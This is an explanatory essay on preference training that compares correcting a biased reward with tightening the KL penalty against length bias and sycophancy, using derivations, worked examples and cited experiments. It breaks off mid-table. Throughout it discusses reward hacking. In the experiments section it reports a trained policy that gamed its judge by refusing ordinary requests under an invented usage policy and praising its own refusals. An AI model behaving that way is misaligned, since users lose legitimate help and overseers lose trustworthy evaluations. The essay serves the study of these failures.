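# Correcting the reward or tightening the KL penalty: remedies for length bias and sycophancy in language model training

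## Two places to correct a biased reward in preference training

Preference training is the stage in which developers adjust a language model to human judgments of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method's roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control. RLHF did much to turn raw text predictors into usable assistants, but it also tends to make their answers longer and more agreeable, whether or not that helps the person asking.

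Developers can correct the scores so that training no longer rewards length or agreement alone. Or they can leave the scores unchanged and keep the model closer to its behavior before this training, which limits how far it can change to raise its scores.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, set out the standard procedure in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on prompts paired with good answers. The result usually serves as the reference policy. ("Policy" just means the language model, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.)

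Next comes the reward model. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt, a person picks the better one, and a network learns to give every answer a single number, its reward r, that accounts for the choices. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

```
P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))
```

Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only reward differences between answers to the same prompt matter, so adding ten points to every answer's reward changes nothing.

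The formula does not represent why a rater chose an answer. If raters pick the longer of two otherwise equal answers 73% of the time, a one-point bonus for length fits the data perfectly. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that many reward functions explain the same comparisons, and that a feature irrelevant to quality can be indistinguishable from a relevant one, however much data there is.

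In the last stage the developers train the policy to maximize

```
expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)
```

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For each response the policy gives, we compute the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference. The divergence is the average of these logarithms. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and large when the policy often gives responses that the reference would hardly ever give.

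Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, one short and one long, and the reference policy gives each half the time. Training moves the policy to the long answer 80% of the time. The divergence is then

```
0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.193
```

If the long answer's reward is one point higher, the move raises expected reward by 0.3. That outweighs the penalty of about 0.10 when β is 0.5, but not the penalty of about 0.39 when β is 2. The exact optimal share of long answers is 88% for the smaller β and 62% for the larger. The calculation is the same whether the extra point comes from better content or more words.

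Papers define β in opposite ways. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, multiply the divergence by 1/β, so a large β in their paper means a loose constraint. Here a larger β always means a tighter constraint, often called a smaller KL budget. The effect of β also depends on the scale of the rewards. As Lamparth and colleagues note, multiplying every reward by some number has the same effect as dividing β by that number. A correction that shrinks the rewards therefore also tightens the constraint, even if β is unchanged.

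Several algorithms can be used for this objective. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) samples answers from the current policy, scores them, and shifts probability toward the better ones in steps of limited size. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples a batch of answers to the same prompt and rates each against the batch average, so it doesn't need the extra network that PPO uses to estimate expected reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) expresses the reward through the policy's own probabilities and trains on the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model, and its formula still includes β. Best-of-N draws N answers from the policy and returns the one with the highest reward, without training the policy further. Increasing N has much the same effect as decreasing β.

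The KL penalty keeps the policy close to the reference policy because a reward model learns from answers the reference policy might plausibly give, and its scores become unreliable on text unlike anything it has seen. When the policy is pushed too hard toward high scores, true quality starts to fall while the learned reward still climbs, which researchers call overoptimization. Rafailov and colleagues report two usual explanations for it. The policy drifts into unfamiliar text, which the penalty is meant to prevent, and the reward model has picked up spurious correlations. Length bias and sycophancy look mostly like the second problem, since the mistaken scores fall on ordinary answers, and that is a first reason to doubt that adjusting β is the natural way to correct them.

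### Length bias

Length bias is a preference for longer responses beyond what their content justifies. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) defines it almost the same way, as the tendency of reward models to score long responses highly regardless of helpfulness.

Suppose a model is given this school problem: "Mia has 12 eggs and uses 5. How many are left?" One response reads "Seven, because 12 − 5 = 7." Another restates the problem, explains that using eggs means subtracting them, does the subtraction, checks it by adding the 5 back, and wishes the reader luck with the rest of the homework. Both are right, but the longer one adds nothing for an adult who wanted the number. A reward model that scores it higher because it is longer has a length bias.

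Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested reward models for length bias using questions from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems. For each question, a language model wrote a wrong answer (184 words on average), a concise right answer (171 words) and a padded right answer (477 words). An unbiased reward model should choose the right answer over the wrong one equally often, padded or not. An older reward model, built on the DeBERTa network, did no better than chance when the right answer was concise, but chose it at a high rate when it was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias and could rank a short wrong answer above a long right one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and apparently overcorrected.

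The bias carries over into the policies that developers train on such rewards. Singhal and Xu (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found that reward gains in RLHF came largely from longer outputs. When they replaced the learned reward with one that measured length and nothing else, they still reproduced most of the improvement over the fine-tuned starting model. The problem has not gone away with newer models and algorithms. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that ordinary GRPO training took the average response of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens on a standard chat benchmark. (A token is a word or a piece of one.)

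The length-only result of Singhal and Xu has two possible explanations, and both are probably true to some degree. Whoever graded the improvement may have shared the reward model's bias toward long answers, or many of the longer answers may really have been better. A fuller answer has room for the caveat, worked step or second option that a user needed, so length carries some information about quality. Lamparth and colleagues treat this partial informativeness as the normal condition of such features. Fein and colleagues accordingly want verbosity to make no difference when correctness stays the same, a target they describe as "not global length neutrality". This is a much narrower demand than making all answers short.

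### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user when accuracy or sound judgment calls for something else. Shapira and colleagues study the factual kind. They let A be a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly a response endorses the stance in the prompt. The stance can be explicit ("I believe climate change is a hoax") or implied, as when someone asks why the so-called experts keep lying about the climate. A policy's sycophancy is the average of A over prompts whose stance is false. The truth of the stance determines which prompts are included in the average, but doesn't affect how A is scored.

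Much of what people ask assistants has no such answer key. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what they call social sycophancy, the affirmation of users themselves, including their actions and self-image. In one case described by the news site The Decoder, someone asked whether it was all right to hang their trash on a tree in a park that had no trash cans. The top-voted human reply on Reddit explained that the lack of cans was deliberate and that visitors were supposed to take their trash with them. GPT-4o called the user's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had not provided bins.

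Cheng and colleagues gave 11,587 prompts to 11 models and measured how often a response explicitly affirmed what the user had done or proposed to do. Overall, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. On 6,560 statements describing harmful, deceptive or illegal actions, they endorsed the action 47% of the time. For ordinary advice questions, the human rate was 39% and the models' rate was "48% higher", which could mean about 87% (if the 48 is percentage points) or about 58% (if it is a proportion).

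These figures have limits. The models tested included GPT-4o and the Llama 3 family, both from 2024, so the numbers describe a past generation of assistants. Reddit's verdicts reflect one community's norms, although Cheng and colleagues got similar results with other baselines. They also acknowledge that endorsement in reply to general advice questions may not always be harmful.

Agreeing with the user is often correct. A model should agree with a user who believes that Paris is the capital of France, or with one who has made a sensible decision and wants to check it. Penalizing all agreement teaches the policy to disagree with people who are right. Penalizing only bad agreement requires knowing which beliefs are false, and in a quarrel between flatmates there may be no fact to look up. Length is easier to penalize because a program can count tokens, although it can't count how many were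 unnecessary. Fein and colleagues found a related difference inside the reward models, where a simple linear edit to the internal activations reduced length bias but was not effective against sycophancy.

### Where to intervene

A developer who wants to weaken length bias or sycophancy can intervene at five points. Changes to the reward, its training data or the judge count as reward-side corrections, but changes to the KL weight do not.

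| Point | Against length bias | Against sycophancy | Kind of remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Add comparisons in which a shorter answer wins on merit | Add comparisons in which correcting the user beats agreeing | Reward-side |
| Reward model | Learn length and quality as separate quantities | Remove the internal signal for agreement | Reward-side |
| Reward formula | Subtract α for each token, or each hundred | Subtract α when a response endorses a false belief | Reward-side |
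| Judge | Compare answers as if they had equal length | Grade against known facts, ignoring the user's opinion | Reward-side |
| KL weight | Raise β | Raise β | KL tightening |

The judge is the person or system that decides which answer is better, and it is often another language model. Correcting the judge changes the reward if its verdicts become training data. If it only grades finished models, correcting it doesn't directly change any policy, but it changes which model looks best and so which one a developer keeps. DPO has no separate reward model to edit, so corrections go into the comparisons or the training formula. With best-of-N, drawing fewer candidates corresponds to raising β.

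The repeated entry in the table's last row reflects both the main attraction of tightening the KL penalty and the main worry about it. Developers can raise β without listing false beliefs or deciding how long an answer should be, and doing so restrains even biases that nobody has noticed yet. But it also restrains the good behavior that the reward model correctly rewards. Correcting the reward can preserve those gains, but only if developers have identified the right feature and can measure it, and only if the policy doesn't shift to a related feature instead, which Lamparth and colleagues warn may happen.

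The two remedies should be compared by how helpful the policy remains after the same reduction in bias. Starting from a policy trained on the uncorrected reward at an ordinary β, one can raise β until the bias falls by half and measure how helpful the resulting policy is. One can then return β to its original value, raise α (or strengthen some other correction) until the bias falls to the same level, and measure helpfulness again. The remedy that leaves the policy more helpful is better at that level of bias but might be worse at another, so a full comparison needs many levels. Comparing a single corrected model with a single uncorrected one can't show which remedy is better.

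Whether a correction appears to work then depends on who measures helpfulness. In experiments with 2,405 participants, Cheng and colleagues found that people rated sycophantic replies roughly 9 to 15% higher in quality than replies that disapproved of what they had done, and were more willing to return for similar advice. If those raters scored helpfulness, a correction that worked perfectly would be recorded as a loss of helpfulness.

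## What a KL penalty can and cannot change when the reward is biased

The training objective, expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, has an exact solution. Before running any experiment, we can use this solution to work out how raising β or editing the reward would change a biased policy.

### The optimal policy

Fix a prompt. Let π_ref(y) be the reference policy's probability of giving response y, and r(y) the response's reward. The policy that maximizes the objective is

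```
π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z
```

where Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's responses. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and a larger β makes the factor grow more slowly.

Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a short proof. Take any policy π, average the logarithm of the formula over π's responses, and rearrange:

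```
expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)
```

The left side is the training objective. On the right, β ln Z doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The objective is therefore largest when π equals π*. Dymetman finds this result in control theory papers from 2005 and 2007, and physicists call the same formula the Boltzmann distribution.

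Real training only approximates π*, because a network can't represent every distribution and developers may stop training early. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same identity to show that the best policy a limited network can represent is the one with the smallest divergence from π*, KL(π ‖ π*).

Dividing one response's probability by another's removes Z:

```
π*(a) / π*(b) = π_ref(a) / π_ref(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β)
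```

The rewards enter only through r/β, so multiplying every reward by c has the same effect as dividing β by c. Raising β from 1 to 4 is therefore equivalent to cutting every reward to a quarter, including the points for correct answers, flattery and padding. An agreement penalty reduces only the points for flattery, and a length penalty reduces only the points for padding.

The main reason to doubt that tightening the KL penalty can remove a particular bias is that training still maximizes an imperfect reward, only over a smaller set of policies. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes this objection. *ARMOR* (2026) similarly describes a very strong KL penalty as a uniform penalty on every departure from the reference policy.

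### Which behaviors become more common

Shapira and colleagues use the formula for π* to determine which behaviors training increases. Let g(y) be 1 when a response shows some behavior and 0 when it doesn't. Then

```
rate of g under π* − rate of g under π_ref = Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / Z
```

with the covariance computed over the reference policy's responses. The proof takes one step. The rate of g under π* is the reference policy's average of g × exp(r/β), divided by Z, and subtracting the reference rate leaves the covariance. A behavior becomes more common exactly when the responses that show it have a higher average exponentiated reward than the responses that don't. It needs no bonus of its own. A habit that merely accompanies something the reward model scores highly will increase too.

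The shift is also proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the behavior's rate under the reference policy. This product is 0.25 when the reference policy agrees half the time and about 0.01 when it agrees 1% of the time. A model that assigns high probability to the correct answer whatever the user believes is therefore hard to make sycophantic unless the reward for agreeing is very large.

When β is large, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the formula simplifies:

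```
shift in g ≈ Cov(g, r) / β
```

The covariance no longer contains β, so under weak optimization, doubling β halves the shift but doesn't change its direction, which the reward determines. For a yes-or-no behavior, the direction depends only on whether responses that show the behavior have a higher average reward than those that don't. Agreement with a false belief increases on prompts where agreeing responses outscore corrections on average, as they did on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts that Shapira and colleagues tested. Where corrections score higher on average, training makes the policy less sycophantic, and raising β reduces that improvement.

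Best-of-N has its own version of the result. Let U(y) be the share of the reference policy's responses whose reward is no higher than that of y. If there are no ties,

```
shift in g = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))
```

As N grows, U^(N−1) becomes tiny for all but the top-ranked responses, so the outcome depends on those few. This formula is exact for the sampling procedure, whereas training only approaches π*. The formula also depends only on ranks, so multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change which of the N candidates is selected, though it changes π* a great deal.

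The rule that β can't change the direction of the effect fails when optimization is strong enough for rare, very high rewards to dominate the average. Shapira and colleagues construct such a case, to which we can add numbers. Suppose that half of the reference policy's responses agree with the user and all have reward 1. The other half are corrections, of which one in twenty is outstanding and has reward 5, while the rest have reward 0. The corrections average only 0.25, so weak optimization increases agreement, to 53% at β = 4. At β = 1, the outstanding corrections have their probabilities multiplied by exp(5), or about 148, before division by Z, and agreement falls to 25%. Tightening the penalty from β = 1 to β = 4 would therefore roughly double the policy's sycophancy. If the rare high-reward responses were flattering instead, strong optimization could increase sycophancy even where weak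 optimization reduced it, and tightening the penalty could remove the increase.

### A worked example

Suppose a user asks a factual question and also mentions a dubious opinion on something else. The reference policy's responses are correct half the time and agree with the opinion half the time, independently. The reward is 1 point for being correct plus 1 point for agreeing. Because the traits are independent and their points add up, the formula for π* splits into a separate factor for each trait:

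```
rate of a trait = 1 / (1 + exp(−points/β))
```

| Points for correct | Points for agreeing | β | Correct | Agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | | | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 73% | 73% |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 56% | 56% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 73% | 50% |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 73% | 95% |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 56% | 68% |

At β = 1, agreement and correctness both rise to 73%. Raising β to 4 lowers both to 56%. Keeping β at 1 but removing the reward point for agreement returns agreement to 50% and leaves correctness at 73%.

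Either remedy can halve the increase in agreement, lowering agreement to about 62%. Tightening the KL penalty to do this requires a β of about 2.1, which also lowers correctness to 62%. Correcting the reward with an agreement penalty of α = 0.53, at β = 1, lowers agreement by the same amount without changing correctness.

We can also compare the two remedies at the same KL divergence. The policy trained without the agreement bonus has a divergence of 0.11 from the reference policy. If we keep the bonus and raise β until the policy's divergence is also 0.11, it is correct only about two-thirds of the time, because half of its divergence comes from agreeing more.

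The last two rows of the table show a larger bias, with 3 reward points for agreeing. Raising β from 1 to 4 cuts the gain in agreement from 45 percentage points to 18 (about 40% of it remains) and the gain in correctness from 23 points to 6 (about 27% remains). Agreement is already close to its maximum at β = 1, so reducing its bonus has little effect at first, while correctness is further from its maximum and falls sooner. When the bias is stronger than the benefit, tightening therefore removes a smaller share of the bias than of the benefit, and this is when a developer would most want to remove the bias.

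If the bonuses were swapped, correctness would keep 40% of its gain and agreement would keep 27%. Even then, the tradeoff isn't obviously good, because the policy would lose 27 percentage points of correctness to reduce agreement by 17.

### The floor set by the reference policy

As β grows, exp(r/β) approaches 1 for every response and π* approaches the reference policy. If agreement adds a fixed bonus to rewards that are otherwise distributed alike, agreeing responses have the higher exponentiated reward at every β. Sycophancy then falls toward the reference policy's own level as β rises but never goes below it. (In the example with the outstanding corrections, agreement did go below that level, but only because the penalty was loose.)

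The reference policy learned from human text and example answers, so it can be sycophantic or long-winded before preference training begins. If it endorses a false belief 30% of the time, and the reward gives agreement a fixed bonus, even an infinite β leaves the rate at 30% and prevents the policy from learning anything else from preference training.

Correcting the reward has no such floor. In the worked example, where each trait earns 1 point, an agreement penalty of α = 2 means that agreeing lowers the reward by 1 point overall. At β = 1, this lowers agreement to 27% and leaves correctness at 73%. Shapira and colleagues aim only to prevent agreement from increasing, and they derive the smallest agreement penalty that does so.

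The one way to get below the floor without editing the reward is to make its multiplier, which is 1/β in the notation used here, negative. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) allows a zero or negative multiplier when the reward is badly misaligned. A multiplier of zero returns the reference policy, and a negative one makes high-reward responses less likely. In the worked example, a multiplier of −1 lowers both agreement and correctness to 27%. A negative multiplier could make sense for a reward that is mostly wrong, but not for one that is mostly right and has a bias.

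### When the unwanted trait carries information

The worked example favors reward corrections because its two traits are independent. Length and quality usually aren't, so suppose the second trait is length, and that 40% of the reference policy's responses are correct and long, 40% are wrong and short, 10% are correct and short, and 10% are wrong and long. Half the responses are still correct, half are still long, and each trait still earns 1 point.

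At β = 1, the shares of correct and long answers now both rise to 83%, because each trait's bonus also promotes the other. Removing the length bonus lowers correctness to 73%. The share of long answers falls only to 64%, still above the 50% reference rate, because correct answers are often long. To return it to 50%, a developer would have to penalize long answers by about 0.57 points, which would lower correctness to 66%. Lamparth and colleagues call a correction an overcorrection if it lowers true quality without shifting the policy toward another bias.

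Tightening the KL penalty does worse than correcting the reward. Reducing the share of long answers to 64% requires a β of about 2.8, at which correctness is also 64%, compared with 73% for the correction. Reducing the share to 50% requires an infinite β, which returns correctness to 50%.

This ordering does not depend on these particular numbers. The reward consists of a bonus for the unwanted trait and a remainder. Among optimal policies that show the trait equally often, those that give the remainder more weight relative to the KL penalty score higher on it. Tightening the KL penalty reduces that weight, while penalizing the trait leaves it unchanged. So when both remedies reduce the trait to the same frequency, penalizing the trait scores at least as high on the remainder as tightening does, regardless of how the trait correlates with quality.

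Correcting the reward doesn't always work better than tightening the KL penalty. Suppose the reward model gives 1 point for length and none for correctness. At β = 1, correctness still rises from 50% to 64%, because long answers are more often right. This may be part of why the length-only reward that Singhal and colleagues tested in *A Long Way to Go* worked so well. Here a length penalty and a larger β have exactly the same effect, because the reward contains only the length bonus. Removing the bonus completely returns the policy to the reference.

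The argument also assumes that "everything else" is quality. If it contains a second bias, the correction preserves that too.

### The case for the KL penalty

The original worked example could include a third trait, say an overconfident tone, that is independent of the others, has a reference rate of 50%, and earns 1 point that nobody has noticed. Removing the agreement bonus would leave overconfidence at 73%. Raising β to 4 would lower it to 56%, even if the developer didn't know about it.

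Some biases may be very hard to list in advance. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stressful working conditions may change what raters prefer. If many raters shift in the same direction, collecting more labels won't average the effect away, and the reward model will learn it. They offer this as a hypothesis and suggest ways to test it, but if they are right, few developers would have written a penalty for this bias.

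A KL limit applies to every behavior at once. By Pinsker's inequality, no behavior's rate can change by more than the square root of half the KL divergence. In the original two-trait example at β = 4, the divergence is about 0.016, so no behavior's rate can rise or fall by more than 9 percentage points.

The penalty is much more selective when the problem is a rare response with a huge reward. If one reference response in a thousand contains a nonsense phrase to which the reward model mistakenly gives 8 extra points, the phrase appears in 75% of the trained policy's responses at β = 1. At β = 4 it appears in fewer than 1%, while correctness keeps 27% of its gain. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, regard this as the attraction of KL divergence, since it is large whenever the policy often does something that the reference policy almost never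 does. The reference policy routinely agrees and writes at length, so the penalty does much less to limit these behaviors.

*Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) gives a condition under which a policy's penalized score is a guaranteed minimum for its expected true reward. The penalized score is the expected learned reward minus β times the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy. The condition is that exp(error/β), where the error is the learned reward minus the true reward, averages at most 1 over the reference policy's responses. The guarantee doesn't require anyone to identify the errors. A larger β permits more errors but lowers the minimum. Because the average is taken over the reference policy's responses, the condition allows larger overestimates of reward on rare responses than on common ones, and length bias and sycophancy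 occur on common ones.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) prove a different guarantee: if the learned and true rewards correlate under the reference policy, a sufficiently strong penalty ensures that training improves true reward. The penalty can be weaker when the correlation is stronger. Their proof uses chi-squared divergence, which they recommend over KL. They count training as reward hacking only if true reward ends up below the reference policy's. By that standard, the original worked example contains no reward hacking, because correctness is above 50% at every β. Agreement still rises just as much, so a guarantee about overall quality can hold while a particular bias grows.

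*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that these guarantees depend on how often extreme rewards occur. If the reward's distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are not very rare, some policies achieve arbitrarily high reward with almost no divergence from the reference policy, yet are no more useful than it. If the distribution is light-tailed, a small divergence permits only a small change in average reward. The paper reports a roughly normal, light-tailed distribution for 16,000 Llama 7B-chat responses scored by the Starling 7B reward model. This result is reassuring about extreme exploits, at least for models of that generation, but has little bearing on an ordinary bonus for agreement.

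Cohen and colleagues also point out that the penalty measures distance from the reference policy, which only imitates the people whose behavior developers trust. An imitator must give some probability to things those people would never do, because it can't rule them out, and training can make those things more likely while adding little divergence. The floor on sycophancy is a milder form of the same problem, since the policy can stay very close to its reference and still be more sycophantic than the people it learned from.

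Developers may also be able to handle unfamiliar responses through the reward itself. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) compared training with and without a KL penalty. The penalty produced a much better policy with an ordinary reward model, but a worse one with a pessimistic reward model, which is trained to avoid overestimating unfamiliar responses.

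## What experiments found when the KL penalty was tightened

Real training only approximates π*, so the last section's predictions need testing. Several groups have varied the KL weight and measured the resulting policies. Most looked for overoptimization in general, which many papers call reward hacking. Only one of the studies below measured length, and none measured sycophancy.

### How far a policy can move before quality falls

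The standard experimental design comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments are expensive, so they replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained other reward models (3 million to 3 billion parameters) on these labels and optimized GPT-3 models against them, using best-of-N or PPO. Because the gold model can score any answer, they could use its scores as a stand-in for the true reward and track them as the policy moved away from its starting point.

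The true reward first rose and then fell, while the learned reward kept climbing. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two simple curves fit the results:

```
best-of-N:  true reward = d × (a − b × d)
PPO:        true reward = d × (a − b × ln d)
```

Here a and b are fitted constants that depend on the method and the reward model. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b), and the PPO curve peaks where ln d = a/b − 1. Larger reward models and more comparisons led to higher true reward, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

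PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N to achieve the same improvement. Best-of-N with 1,000 candidates reaches only about 5.9 nats (the unit of KL divergence when using natural logarithms). Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare the amount of optimization across methods. They also point out that a very small but well-targeted change can alter behavior substantially while adding little KL divergence. Length bias and sycophancy are plausible examples.

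Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall with DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of β, and GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. Policies with the loosest KL budgets did best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. At the same β, the 1B model ended up much further from its reference policy than the larger models did, and IPO generally stayed closer than DPO.

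One reason for this loose control is that DPO adjusts the probabilities of recorded answers and never samples new ones. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and raters have seen only the first two, preferring the first in one comparison and the second in another. Rafailov and colleagues show that a policy choosing between these two at random then has the lowest possible DPO loss, but so does a policy that always gives the third answer.

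How large should the KL budget be? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, relate it to M, the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. In their simplified model, the true rewards of responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. Two limits apply:

- A policy within K nats of a reference policy that takes no account of reward can gain at most σ√(2K).
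- M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The policy can't do better than choosing the best of these.

Together they give

```
gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))
```

The KL budget should therefore grow roughly as ln(pM). A smaller budget wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks overoptimization. If 1% of responses were relevant to each prompt, 100,000 comparisons would support a budget of about 7.6 nats, and doubling the data would add about 0.7 nats.

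To test the dependence on data, Aouad and colleagues trained Qwen3 reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70B gold model. The peak gain in true reward grew linearly with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. Without label noise, this curve explained 97 to 99% of the variation, although ln M fit almost as well for the smallest reward model. They used best-of-N and reweighted sampled responses instead of training policies. The experiments support the predicted growth of the peak gain but don't directly test the rule for setting the budget.

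The labels in these experiments also came from the true reward, with no error beyond random noise. More labels don't average out a preference that raters share, such as one for longer answers, so a KL budget that grows with the data would give the policy more room to exploit that preference.

### What the penalty adds to stopping early

Gao and colleagues ran most of their PPO experiments with no KL penalty. In one set, with a 1.2B policy and a 1.2B reward model, they varied the penalty coefficient β. At a given KL divergence, the penalized runs had a higher learned reward than the unpenalized run, but no measurably higher true reward. A larger β made the true reward level off earlier, much as stopping training sooner would have.

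This fits the theory in the last section. Among policies at a given divergence, one with the form of π* has the highest learned reward, so a penalty should help training reach a higher learned reward at the same divergence. In this experiment, the extra learned reward did not improve the gold model's score. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may depend heavily on other training settings. PPO's limited step size also slows the policy's drift from its starting point, even when β is zero.

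Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the test with newer models. Their gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They trained a Qwen3-14B judge to imitate its 0-to-9 scores, then used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B against that judge. They tried KL weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The trained Llama model showed similar reward hacking at every KL weight when gpt-oss-120b graded its answers.

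In describing this sweep, they associate high scores from the training judge with KL weights larger than 0.01. This is puzzling, because a heavier penalty should make high scores harder to reach. "Larger" may be a slip for "smaller", but the finding about the gold judge is the same either way.

The penalties tested were also weaker than their weights may suggest. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each batch of answers to a prompt, so an answer one standard deviation better than another leads it by one point. At β = 0.1, the formula for π* then multiplies the better answer's relative probability by e^10, or roughly 22,000, though this is only a rough guide because the standard deviation changes during training. The sweep is good evidence that mild penalties didn't prevent hacking, but a much stronger penalty might have.

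Liu and colleagues seemed to have more success when they changed the judge. Judges that reasoned before scoring produced policies that gpt-oss-120b rated highly. However, the Llama policy earned these ratings by refusing requests, citing an invented usage policy that prohibited them, and then assessing its own refusal favorably. It also misled GPT-4.1, which preferred it to Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on the creative-writing part of another benchmark. This is a problem for any experiment that uses a model to measure true quality, including most of those discussed here.

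The best evidence for the KL penalty comes from Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained Qwen 2.5 models with no penalty, with a KL penalty, or with their own method, gradient regularization. The first three rows below give win rates against reference answers to general instructions, judged by GPT-4.1 Nano. The other rows give accuracy on GSM8K.

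| Reward used in training | Model size | Before | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Reward model | 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Reward model | 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Language model judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language model judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
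| Rule-based check | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule-based check | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

Models trained with a KL penalty did better than models trained without one every time, whether the reward came from a reward model or a language model judge. When the 1.5B model was trained against a judge, its accuracy fell to 1.9% without the penalty and rose to 55.5% with it.

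The apparent conflict with Gao and colleagues arises partly because they compared policies at equal divergence, whereas Ackermann and colleagues compared each method's final policies. If unpenalized training runs too far, a penalty can easily beat it even when stopping the unpenalized run at the right time would have worked just as well. But this can't be the whole explanation. In the reward model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues tuned the strength of the penalty and stopped every run early based on its win rate during training, and the penalty still gained 4 to 9 percentage points.

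Without regularization, the policies trained against a judge learned to exploit it with excessive brackets and new HTML tags. A KL penalty is well suited to suppressing such rare text, so its success here is little evidence that it would also keep answers from becoming longer or more agreeable.

Gradient regularization penalizes the squared size of the training gradient, which steers the policy toward regions where small changes barely affect the reward. The rationale is that hacks often lie on sharp peaks of the learned reward and good answers on broad plateaus. Gradient regularization beat the KL penalty in every row of the table. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that it could favor a plateau where the reward is wrong, although they didn't observe this. Length bias may well form such a plateau, since adding a sentence usually changes the reward only a little.

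They also tested a variant of the KL penalty that periodically replaces the reference policy with the current policy. In theory, the optimal policy after i rounds is the same as with the original reference and a penalty of β/i. But on the Reddit summarization task, these resets raised the win rate of a Pythia 1B model from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no fixed β they tried matched that. Two methods with the same theoretical optimum can therefore produce quite different policies, which limits how much we can infer from the formula for π* alone.

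### Correcting the reward can remove the need for a penalty

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* has the only experiment in this group that turned both the KL penalty and a reward correction on and off. The correction makes the reward model pessimistic by repeatedly picking the highest-scoring of 64 sampled answers and lowering its score relative to those of reference answers. It also keeps the reward model accurate on the recorded comparisons.

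The policies were Pythia 1B models trained with PPO to summarize Reddit posts, and a Qwen 2.5 32B judge compared their summaries with human ones:

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | On | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | Off | 7.2% | 192.6 |
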